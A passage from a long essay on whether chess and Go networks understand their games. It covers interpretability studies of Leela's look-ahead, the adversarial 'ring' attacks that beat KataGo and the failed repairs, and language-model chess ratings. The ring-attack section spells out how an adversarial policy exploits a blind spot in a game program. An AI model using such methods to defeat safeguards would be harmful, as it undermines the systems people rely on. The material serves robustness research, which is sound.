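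The researchers also found one route the information takes. Components called attention heads let the activations for one square draw on those for another. One head in the twelfth layer often passes information from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. This connection is one number out of about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting it reduced the winning move's chances by the equivalent of a drop from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less.

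Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues inspected examples and identified 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In the example, they could stop the rook heads from passing on information from h4, so that the network could still take the rook's move into account but not the checkmate it gives. In 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested this way, the probability of the winning move fell by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

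A probe trained on Leela's internal activations to predict where White's second move would land, given where the first one landed, was right 92 per cent of the time. A probe trained on a network with random weights was right 15 per cent of the time. Together with the experiments on whether Leela uses this information, this is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in at least some positions.

Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles that Leela solved, so their results don't show that it looks ahead in every position, and they don't claim that it does. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as White's first move, usually because White had sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. They also followed only one continuation in each puzzle, so they could not say whether Leela compares different lines.

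Leela's single pass contains something like calculation, which complicates the comparison between networks and intuition. A network that plays well without a search program had seemed to support Dreyfus's idea that an expert can see the right move without calculating. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network built by Ruoss and colleagues, which has a similar design and strength, may also contain something like calculation. The finding about Leela doesn't show that McDermott was right to suspect unnoticed calculation behind a grandmaster's insight, but it does show that a player can look ahead even if no one, including its designers, arranged for it to do so.

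### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the study to longer continuations and found that Leela uses information up to seven moves ahead. The count includes both sides' moves, starting with the one Leela is about to play, so the seventh is Leela's own fourth. The information gets weaker with distance. A probe of Leela predicted where the seventh move would land only slightly better than a probe of a network with random weights.

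How far Leela looked ahead depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. A later move by White mattered most when Black had just captured the piece White had moved and White's next move went to a different square. It mattered much less when White recaptured on the square Black had just moved to. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified was important mainly in the first kind of position, especially when the line ended in checkmate. Another head was more important in longer lines without a checkmate.

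Cruz also tested whether Leela compares alternatives, using 609 positions where it gave two moves roughly equal chances. Disrupting the information about White's second move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it rejected a move because the continuation no longer looked good. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* supports this picture with a different method. It broke the network's calculation into simpler parts, checked their roles by intervening on them, and found what it calls parallel reasoning.

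Even so, Cruz admits that he can't tell whether Leela is planning or is just good at matching patterns. The two may not be so different. If Leela represents a later move and chooses its present move partly because of it, it is looking ahead, even if it learned to do so from patterns in its training. It is still unclear how general this ability is. Leela seems to handle the same pattern of captures similarly whether it comes at the start of a line or several moves later, which is evidence for a general ability. But its dependence on particular patterns suggests a collection of specialised methods, whereas a textbook search program applies the same procedure to every position. Cruz proposes testing Leela on chess with slightly different rules, which would help to show how far its methods extend.

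### Right answers that the network does not play

A network that looks ahead can still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of puzzles in which Leela's network favours the winning move in one of its middle layers but then outputs a different move.

To see which moves a middle layer of a chess network favours, researchers skipped the contributions of all the later layers and sent the activations straight to the part of the network that chooses a move. This let them enter each layer as a player in a tournament, in which the first layer was rated 609, the second-to-last 1670 and the complete network 2268. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, later ones favoured checks, and the complete network chose the right move, a knight sacrifice.

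Often the network found the winning move and then dropped it for another, and the researchers call these cases forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection of puzzles as Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 that Leela solved and 8,648 that it had forgotten. About 46 per cent of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. The network also estimates who will win, and in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move it chose.

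A middle layer might find the right move by luck, because these layers tend to favour attacking moves and the solution to a puzzle is often an attacking move. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The square of White's second move was again unusually important, and a probe could read where that move would land with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for the solved puzzles. They also cut the connection in the twelfth layer in forgotten puzzles where the network showed signs of looking ahead and still favoured the winning move just before the last layer. In about 30 per cent of these, the winning move was then no longer the top choice, so the network seems to have favoured it because it looked ahead. Luck or a bias towards attacks is harder to rule out in the rest.

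To find out why the network changed its choice, the researchers measured how each layer's preferred moves affected the safety of both kings and the threats on each side. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers altered activations near the end of the network so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice, it played the winning move in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the best version of this change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

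With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The change therefore does more than let through answers the network had already found. It also makes the network play more boldly, which helps because so many of the puzzles call for a sacrifice. This supports the researchers' claim that caution is a main cause of the forgotten puzzles, but it doesn't show exactly how the last layers override the look-ahead. The researchers ran these tests on only one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in several.

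Training on the forgotten puzzles would have taught the network to play the winning moves. The network was trained to match the results of a search rather than to solve puzzles, and when the researchers ran that search on these positions, it gave the winning move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. Most likely such positions had never come up in training, and the network applied a habit that works well in ordinary games. The complete engine also finds most of these moves if it has enough time to search.

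Leela's network fails in these puzzles if understanding a position means playing it well, but it seems to pass in at least some of them if understanding means having an inner model that represents what would happen next. A cautious human player may likewise notice a sacrifice, see that it probably wins, and play something safer. She saw the sacrifice, though her opponent might reasonably doubt that she understood how strong it was. A single bad move is therefore weak evidence about what a player represents internally.

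### One network at different strengths

In September 2026, Litman studied how a network's calculation changes when it plays better, in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. The network, Maia-3, predicts what a person with a given rating would play. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that it is correct 57.1 per cent of the time. Because the rating is one of the network's inputs, Litman could raise the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights.

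He concentrated on knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once and so wins the queen. At each rating, he switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much this affected the score for the fork. He then averaged the heads' layers, weighting each head by the size of its effect. For example, if a head in layer 2 had an effect of 0.6 and a head in layer 6 had an effect of 0.2, the weighted average would be (2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 3. If the deeper head's effect grew to 0.6, the average would move to layer 4, even though the shallower head's effect had not changed.

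He found that the average depth for knight forks increased by about 0.88 of a layer between ratings of 700 and 2500, in a network of only eight layers, and that it rose at every step of 100 rating points. One head in an early layer had much the same effect at all ratings. Two deeper heads became four to eight times as important, and at 2500 they accounted for about 30 per cent of the total effect. One of these two mostly connects squares a knight's move apart, and often links a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could fork it.

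Forks by other pieces moved only a little over half a layer. The best move other than the fork also moved deeper, and so did blunders, even though both became less likely as the rating rose. The network's greater confidence in good moves therefore doesn't fully explain the change. The change also didn't depend on how hard the move was to find, since checkmates in one, two and three moves showed similar shifts.

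Litman compares the result with a finding that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because a deeper layer is a later stage in the calculation, not a later move in the game. A stronger setting might use more layers to examine the current position more carefully. The main analysis covers only one size of the network, and Chessformer describes its findings about the model's inner workings as preliminary.

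Still, the study partly answers the question, raised by Chase and Simon's experiments, of whether networks and chess masters respond to the same features of a position. A head that picks out squares from which a knight could fork two pieces responds to something any chess coach would recognise. It is also a little like one of the masters' chunks, since it applies to any position with the right arrangement of pieces. Work on networks cannot show whether a master's brain does anything similar.

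### Why Searle and Boden would be unmoved

Searle could accept all these results. A man in the chess room might keep a diagram of the position in his notes and use it to decide which symbols to pass out, without knowing that it was a chessboard. If somebody secretly erased a pawn from the diagram, his answers would change to fit, but he still would not know that he was playing chess.

The experiments weaken one reply that Searle might have made, that the board exists only in the mind of the person reading the activations. The network's predictions depended on the board before researchers built a probe to read it. Lyre should find this more persuasive than Searle would. If a pattern functions as a pawn, and deleting it changes which moves the network predicts as legal, the pattern is a good candidate for what Lyre calls functional grounding. But it doesn't make the network a member of the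 community of chess players, so he could still deny that the network plays chess.

Boden's objection is just as hard to answer by looking inside a network. Karvonen found that his network also estimates how good the players are, because weak and strong players make different moves. When games began with 20 random moves, it won only 16.7 per cent of them against Stockfish's weakest setting. The odd opening may have lowered its estimate of the players' skill, so that it predicted weak moves. When Karvonen added a pattern associated with skilled players to its activations, it won 43.2 per cent, so it could play considerably better than it had been playing. A person who held back in this way would be losing on purpose, but Karvonen had trained the network only to predict the next character, not to win.

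Leela's network is a better candidate for wanting to win, since it learned from games in which a search looked for winning moves. But when one of its layers favours a checkmate and the network finally plays a quiet move, nothing in the experiments suggests that the missed win matters to it. Haugeland could add that the Othello network worked out the legal moves for impossible boards without objecting to them.

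## What the defeats of superhuman Go programs show

If understanding Go means playing it well from any position, even the strongest programs do not meet that standard. Programs that beat every professional have lost badly in unusual positions, sometimes to people who would have no chance against them in a normal game. These defeats are the strongest evidence from play that the programs lack some understanding of Go. AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol gave an early hint of this weakness.

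### Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo had won three games when Lee, playing White in the fourth, placed a stone between two black stones near the centre of the board. Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’*, reports that Lee thought for six minutes before playing it and that people soon called the move the Touch of God. AlphaGo's policy network had put the chance of an opponent playing it at 1 in 10,000. Redmond, the match commentator, hadn't foreseen the move either, but he recognised at once what it threatened.

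AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* reports that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wrote on Twitter during the game that the program had rated its position as good until about move 87. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol finally beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* notes that some of AlphaGo's moves looked more like errors than strategy. The program eventually resigned.

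The low probability helps explain why move 78 caught AlphaGo unprepared. In the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude points out that the search would hardly have examined the move before Lee played it. With the formula and invented values used earlier for move 37, a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets its first visit after about four million visits to the expected move. Google also put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's own move 37 at 1 in 10,000, so AlphaGo could find one very unlikely move for itself and still overlook one by its opponent.

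But after Lee played his move, AlphaGo could spend all its time on the replies, and it still chose a bad one and misjudged the position for several moves. The poor moves near the end are easier to explain, because a program trained to treat every defeat as equally bad gains little by playing sensibly once it is losing.

One lost game is weak evidence that a program lacks some piece of understanding, just as Kasparov's opening blunder was weak evidence that he did. To show that a program does, someone would have to beat it in the same way repeatedly.

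### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, defeated KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They used an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one particular program by finding its weaknesses.

The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for positions in which KataGo would make mistakes. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the adversary had no access to the weights.

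The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game to the full program. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version each time it was winning often enough. Later they also let KataGo search more.

The first adversary exploited the scoring. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed, and the game ended. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, an area doesn't count as territory while enemy stones remain in it, so the adversary won. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9 per cent of games. In a sample of these games, KataGo's network predicted just before the end that KataGo would win by about 135 points.

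The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and this adversary lost every game. They trained another against the protected program, using about 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It won all 1,048 of its games against protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also beat the unprotected program, even when KataGo searched far more than it needed to beat the best human players.

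| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also picked five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits to find a move that would save the game. It chose a losing move in all five.

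Yet the adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. So novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices. Elo ratings can't describe this circle because they place all players on a single scale. A very high rating from ordinary games therefore doesn't guarantee good play against every opponent.

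### The ring

The adversary wins by capturing one very large group. It starts by placing a few stones, often four in a square, in one quarter of the board, where any good player would consider them dead. KataGo surrounds them, and its stones form a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside, gradually reducing its liberties.

KataGo can save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which have few liberties, but it has to do so before the adversary captures the ring. Suppose it is KataGo's turn, and it needs three more moves to capture the inner stones while the adversary needs five to capture the ring. KataGo can play elsewhere twice and still capture first. If it plays elsewhere a third time, the adversary's next move leaves the adversary needing only two more while KataGo still needs three, so KataGo loses the ring.

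A beginner can do this count by following the ring around the board with a finger. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189 and won by a huge margin. They think a player with only a few months' experience might have found a way to save it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until late in these games, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

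### Beating the programs by hand

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the plan without a computer's help. He set up an inner group, let the program surround it, and surrounded the program's stones in turn. Meanwhile, he secured enough of the rest of the board that the capture would decide the game.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the Go server KGS. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage that a professional would expect to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, when they used 100,000 visits per move.

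His wins make it unlikely that the adversary had just found an odd sequence of moves that happened to make KataGo's network fail. The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against Facebook's ELF OpenGo, although it had trained only against KataGo. These are low rates, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs. Other people have since used rings to beat more programs, including the Chinese program FineArt.

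KataGo's developer, David Wu, already knew that Go programs misjudged rings. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalled that when people first noticed the problem in 2020 or 2021, he tested several programs and found that they all had it. But rings are very rare in ordinary games, and nobody knew that an opponent could produce them at will.

### Three attempts at a repair

Rings are easy to recognise and explain, but teaching a program about them has proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of doing so, and new adversaries beat all of them.

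Wu had already tried to repair KataGo. From December 2022, he started about one in 1,250 of its training games from positions with rings, and he later raised the share to a few in every thousand. After some months the original adversary hardly ever won. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, it won 47 per cent of its games against the May 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues then beat the December 2023 version. Wu added positions from their attacks to KataGo's training, but Tseng and colleagues also beat the May 2024 version.

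One of their adversaries beat the December 2023 version without using a ring. The adversary led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to capture a stone in return, but doing so would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries but lost many games to the last one and to new ones. It was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 per cent of its games to the version it had started from.

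The third defence was a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas, and Wu suspected that this made it judge large groups by local features. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. They estimate that it played as well as top professionals when given enough search. It still misjudged rings, and even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of the games between them.

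| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
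| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each attack on KataGo in this table took between 5 and 26 per cent as much computing as the version it beat. The defences did make the programs harder to beat. For example, the new adversary that won 81 per cent of its games after the nine rounds won only 4 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

But the new rings look much like the old ones to a person. They differ in size, position and the stones inside them, but are no harder to defend. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur who took over from the program at the critical moment would almost always make the right move.

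### KataGo in 2026

No later test of the ring attack appears to have been published, so it isn't clear whether current versions of KataGo still have the weakness. They remain stronger than any person in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul, but he had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

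Shin lost the first game after KataGo's second move surprised him. The move made a month of his preparation useless, though he thought it might have lost KataGo about a point. In the deciding game, he avoided fights and concentrated on territory. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won by 11.5 points and that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 per cent. Some analysts had thought a top player might need a six-stone handicap. Shin said he still couldn't be sure of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

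Neither report mentions a ring. Shin seems to have won by protecting his head start, so the match is weak evidence about whether KataGo understands which groups are alive. He noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Self-play may explain this, because a trick that works only if the opponent blunders will usually fail against a copy of the program.

### A missing concept or an illusion?

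KataGo may have learned only to recognise a pattern that nearly always accompanies living groups, without learning what a living group is. Wu has suggested that the network may judge a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours and adding up the liberties. This works along a line of stones, but around a ring the information returns to where it started and the network counts the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties might then seem to have six after two trips round and nine after three, and so look very safe.

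In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion, Wu says that such a method would work in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. He is more than 70 per cent confident that something like this is the main cause, together with the design of convolutional networks and the shortage of rings in the training games. The transformer experiment is evidence against blaming the convolutional design, but rings are rare in self-play whatever the network. The explanation cannot simply be a missing liberty count, because KataGo's ordinary code calculates these counts and supplies them to the network.

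A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng's study, had also blamed convolution but withdrew the idea after the transformer result. He suggested that the newer attacks delay the loss for so many moves that the network fails to predict it. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that delay matters. In games the adversary won, versions of KataGo that searched more made the fatal mistake about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six for versions that searched less.

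On a more favourable interpretation, KataGo knows what a living group is but misjudges groups that form a ring. People know what length is, yet two equal lines look unequal when the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward. An unusual shape might mislead KataGo in the same way, even though it judges ordinary groups extremely well.

Wang and colleagues themselves use the word "illusion" to describe what they found inside the network. They took a position with a doomed ring and changed the colour of one stone. This broke the ring but left the best move and the fate of every group the same, yet KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. The change was clearest in two or three of the 256 sets of activations in the network's 26th layer, and training on rings had altered the same sets.

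So something in the network responds to whether the stones form a ring, even when this makes no difference to the game. The researchers warn that the cause may lie in an earlier layer. They also didn't test whether altering those activations would make KataGo save its rings. Li and colleagues did that kind of test on the Othello network by altering its internal representation of the board.

KataGo also has weaknesses unrelated to rings. It gave away the two stones and passed too early, and its developer had to add code to help it read ladders. Wang and colleagues also constructed a position in which Black can win by joining two groups whenever White plays between them, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 per cent of the games. People have many illusions too, but the number of separate repairs suggests that KataGo relies on a collection of methods that work in the usual cases.

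People can also learn not to trust an illusion. Someone who has measured the lines still sees them as unequal but trusts the measurement. KataGo's closest equivalent to measuring is more search. With 500,000 visits, it found the winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made a losing move with 1,600. But even a billion visits were not always enough against a better-trained adversary. KataGo also doesn't learn from a defeat during a match, so the same trap can work in the next game.

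The comparison with people is a little unfair to the programs, because the adversary trained for the equivalent of six years on one graphics processor against an opponent that never changed. Nobody has trained against a human player this way, and Lee might have exploitable habits too if he forgot each game as soon as it ended. Still, a human champion probably wouldn't keep making a mistake that a novice could see.

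Avoiding the trap doesn't always show understanding either. An early version of KataGo became harder to beat with one of the adversary's first strategies, probably because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, and some happened to save the group. Tseng and colleagues note that some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This habit might protect them from a ring attack until they learn that such captures usually waste a move.

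One way to tell a missing concept from a blind spot is to explain the mistake once. A person who knows what it means for a group to be alive can then count the liberties of any ring, while someone who has only memorised safe-looking shapes may need many examples. KataGo can't follow an explanation, so the nearest test is to train it on some rings and see how it handles others. It learned to defend the rings it had practised, but it still lost to slightly different ones, even after nine rounds of training in which 18 per cent of its games were against an adversary. This favours the view that the concept is missing, at least for rings.

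Finding the cause inside the network would be better evidence. One layer might correctly represent a ring as doomed and later layers override it, as happens with some winning moves in Leela's chess network. KataGo would then have the concept but fail to use it, and correcting the later layers should help with rings of every size. If researchers found no layer that distinguishes doomed rings from safe ones, it would be much harder to call the mistake an illusion.

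## Common sense and knowledge beyond the board

KataGo can't follow an explanation of its mistakes about rings, because it deals only with Go positions and has no language. Many people consider this stronger evidence against understanding than any lost game. McDermott defended Deep Blue against the charge of blind calculation, but he thought that intelligence was mainly a matter of breadth and that Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent in the full sense. It could win at chess, but it couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or hold a conversation about the game it had just won.

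The same complaint appears in an old saying, repeated by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, that artificial intelligence is a machine that can make a perfect chess move while the room is on fire.

### What a game program doesn't know

These remarks combine three claims: game programs know nothing about the world, can't apply what they learn in one game to another, and can't explain their moves.

The claim about the world is plainly true of AlphaZero, which receives grids of numbers showing where the pieces are and couldn't learn about a fire from them. But that doesn't show that AlphaZero fails to understand chess. According to legend, Archimedes was so absorbed in a geometrical diagram that he paid no attention to the Roman soldier who then killed him. He may have lacked common sense, but nobody concludes that he didn't understand geometry. Deep Blue wouldn't play better chess if it had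 a camera to recognise the pieces and a mechanical arm to pick them up.

Carchidi mentions an argument by Svensson that intelligence depends on an organic body, which would make "artificial intelligence" a contradiction in terms. On that view, giving a machine a camera, an arm, or more knowledge would not make it intelligent.

Being able to adapt to similar games has more to do with understanding chess itself. If the rules forbid castling, a player who knows why it protects the king can work out what to do instead, while one who has only learned that castling usually turns out well has no basis for choosing an alternative. Being able to explain moves also matters, although strong human players are often poor at it.

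### What DeepMind built into AlphaGo Zero

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, traces this narrowness to the way DeepMind built its programs. He treats what a person or a machine can do as depending on four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and hardly any a. AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, because it had the built-in features that Carchidi listed, drawing on Marcus. Marcus counts the tree search under both a and r, and the board and the rules under r.

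Choosing those features took knowledge of the games. Treating rotated positions as equivalent helped AlphaGo Zero but would have done harm in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. People at DeepMind, not the program, noticed this difference and left the technique out of AlphaZero's training.

DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which discovered the tunnel in Breakout, started with much less. It received the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and had no built-in rules or tree search. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried this system on Go and didn't report the failure, but he offers no evidence. He concludes that AlphaGo Zero played so well partly because of the structure its programmers had added.

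In his view, that structure also ties each program to one game on one board. A person looking at a Go position could tell you whether it is symmetrical, whether there are more black stones than white, and where to play in order to lose territory on purpose. AlphaGo Zero could do none of this. Some of these tests seem unfair to me. The network's activations might well contain a count of the stones, but its only outputs are moves and a value, so it can't report the count. Losing territory on purpose is a better test. A programmer could make the program do this with a small change to the search, but nobody could get it to do so by asking.

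Marcus expected that a single system for both board games and Atari games would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's systems had. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2019, used one method for both, though it trained a separate network for each game. It searched using learned predictions of its moves' effects instead of hand-written rules, which removed some of the game-specific knowledge Marcus had pointed to. But he was at least partly right, because MuZero kept the tree search and needed new machinery to learn its predictions.

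### From one game to another

TechTalks' *The problem with anthropomorphizing artificial intelligence* accepts AlphaZero's success at three games as a limited kind of generalisation. However, the three programs shared only a training method. No network used anything learned from another game, and the chess network can't take in a Go position because its input has no way to represent stones.

People don't transfer all their skill from one game to another either. A chess master who takes up Go starts as a beginner, since the thousands of patterns she knows from chess are no use. But she already knows what a threat is and why a player might give up something small for a larger gain. She could also play a legal game after a few minutes' explanation, whereas AlphaZero needed a new network and millions of games.

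Chess with slightly different rules is a closer test. DeepMind researchers, working with Kramnik, used AlphaZero to study several variants, including one without castling and one in which players may capture their own pieces. They trained a new network for each. But a grandmaster could play chess without castling the afternoon they learned the rule, and would mainly have to rethink where the king is safe.

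This doesn't show that the old network would have been useless. The researchers trained again because they wanted to know how each version looks when played as well as possible. AlphaZero's search gets its legal moves from ordinary code, so a programmer could forbid castling in that code without changing the network. The program would probably still beat any person, though it might misjudge positions where a king is stuck in the centre. It would do much worse at a version in which the winner is the first player to lose all their pieces. Cruz proposed roughly this kind of test for Leela, in which an old network is tried on a range of new rules to see how much of its knowledge still applies after each change.

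KataGo overcomes one of the limits Marcus described, because a single network plays on boards of several sizes and under several sets of rules. The network applies the same calculation to each small area of the board, whatever the board's size, and takes the rules in force as part of its input. But KataGo was trained on these sizes and rules, so it has learned a family of related games. Its input has no way to represent a newly invented rule, and AlphaGo had the same limitation with Tibetan Go.

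### Mitchell's objection to "learns" and "goal"

Because of limits like these, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to some of the words people use for game programs. We expect people who learn something to be able to use it in other situations, so "AlphaGo learned to play Go" suggests more than the program can do. She has a similar objection to saying that AlphaGo's goal was to beat the best human players. Mitchell calls such words "wishful mnemonics", a phrase she took from McDermott, who in the 1970s made fun of programmers who named parts of their programs after abilities they only hoped the parts would have.

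Mitchell objects to these words, as Dijkstra did, but for a different reason. He thought they made programmers reason badly about their own code, while she worries that they lead people to expect abilities the program lacks. Her worry is a good reason to be careful with "learns", but it applies less to someone like Butlin, who says exactly what he means by a goal and which kind of training produces one.

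TechTalks similarly criticises the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who wrote that AlphaZero had discovered the principles of chess on its own and "seemed to express insight". The article argues that AlphaZero is only optimising for a win and has no mental model of the game. Understating what a program does can mislead people as much as overstating it, and the claim that AlphaZero has no mental model now looks wrong. Researchers have since found that its network represents threats, and that Leela's similar network uses information about later moves.

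### How well language models play

Language models have the opposite strengths. Until recently, most of them could barely play, but they learn from an enormous amount of text, including chess books and arguments about famous games, and can discuss a match, a fire or almost anything else. If a current model were told during a game that the room was on fire, it would almost certainly tell its opponent to leave.

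In August 2025 the data-science website Kaggle and Google DeepMind opened the Game Arena, where language models play games against one another. An announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* said the models were doing "not very well atm". Eight of them played a knockout exhibition, which OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom reports that they received only text, had no tools and got no help checking whether their moves were legal. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the official ranking would rest on more than a hundred matches between each pair of models, because a knockout is weak evidence of which model is best.

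Models did just as poorly in other tests from that year. In *ChessArena* (2025), the top place went to Maia-1100, a small network that imitates weak amateurs. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) used 100 new positions from computer-generated games, so no model could have read the answers. In December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40 per cent. Five human players, most with ratings between 1700 and 2400, tried 20 puzzles each and scored between 40 and 75 per cent.

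*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 language models against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models could ask to see the board and a list of legal moves. Only models trained to reason at length before answering scored more than half the points. The others won 0.7 per cent of their games on average, and lost 71.9 per cent by failing to give valid replies. At one setting, o3 won all 30 of its games. At a lower setting, it also played a chess engine, and its results gave it an Elo rating of about 758.

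Some of these failures had little to do with chess. The model o4-mini's score against the random player rose from 73.3 to 96.7 per cent when Kolasani and colleagues included the board and the legal moves in the question, so that the model only had to name its move.

The newest models are much better. The website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates ratings from games and listed these figures in mid-November 2026. The words in brackets show how much reasoning the model did before each move.

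| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Random moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
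| GPT-5 (minimal) | 201 | 112–289 | 214 | 91.9% |

Lichess ratings run higher than those of the international chess federation. The website estimates that the federation would rate GPT-6 Astra at about 1763, the level of a decent club player, and Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2132. Most of these models have played only a few games, and other rankings disagree widely. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, records a rating of 1869 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on another list. *ChessBench* (2026) quotes 1149 for the same model from a third, though the language model Claude wrote that analysis, so its figures need checking. The lists use different opponents and scales, and probably treat illegal moves differently. The best language models now seem to play like good amateurs, far below the level of Stockfish.

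Reasoning before the move greatly improves play. On the Lichess-based list, Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 with minimal reasoning and 1866 with a medium amount. AlphaGo Zero depended on its search in much the same way.

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, does no such reasoning but still outplays many later models. A version of GPT-3.5 made for conversation is at the bottom of the same list, with fewer than half its moves legal. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI built the Instruct version to continue a text, so it can continue the record of a game, much as Karvonen's small network did. Training a language model on chess can make it stronger still, and *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of 2630, which is grandmaster level, for a Llama model trained this way. Skill at conversation and skill at chess therefore depend on rather different training, even in the same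 type of network.

### Illegal moves in strange positions

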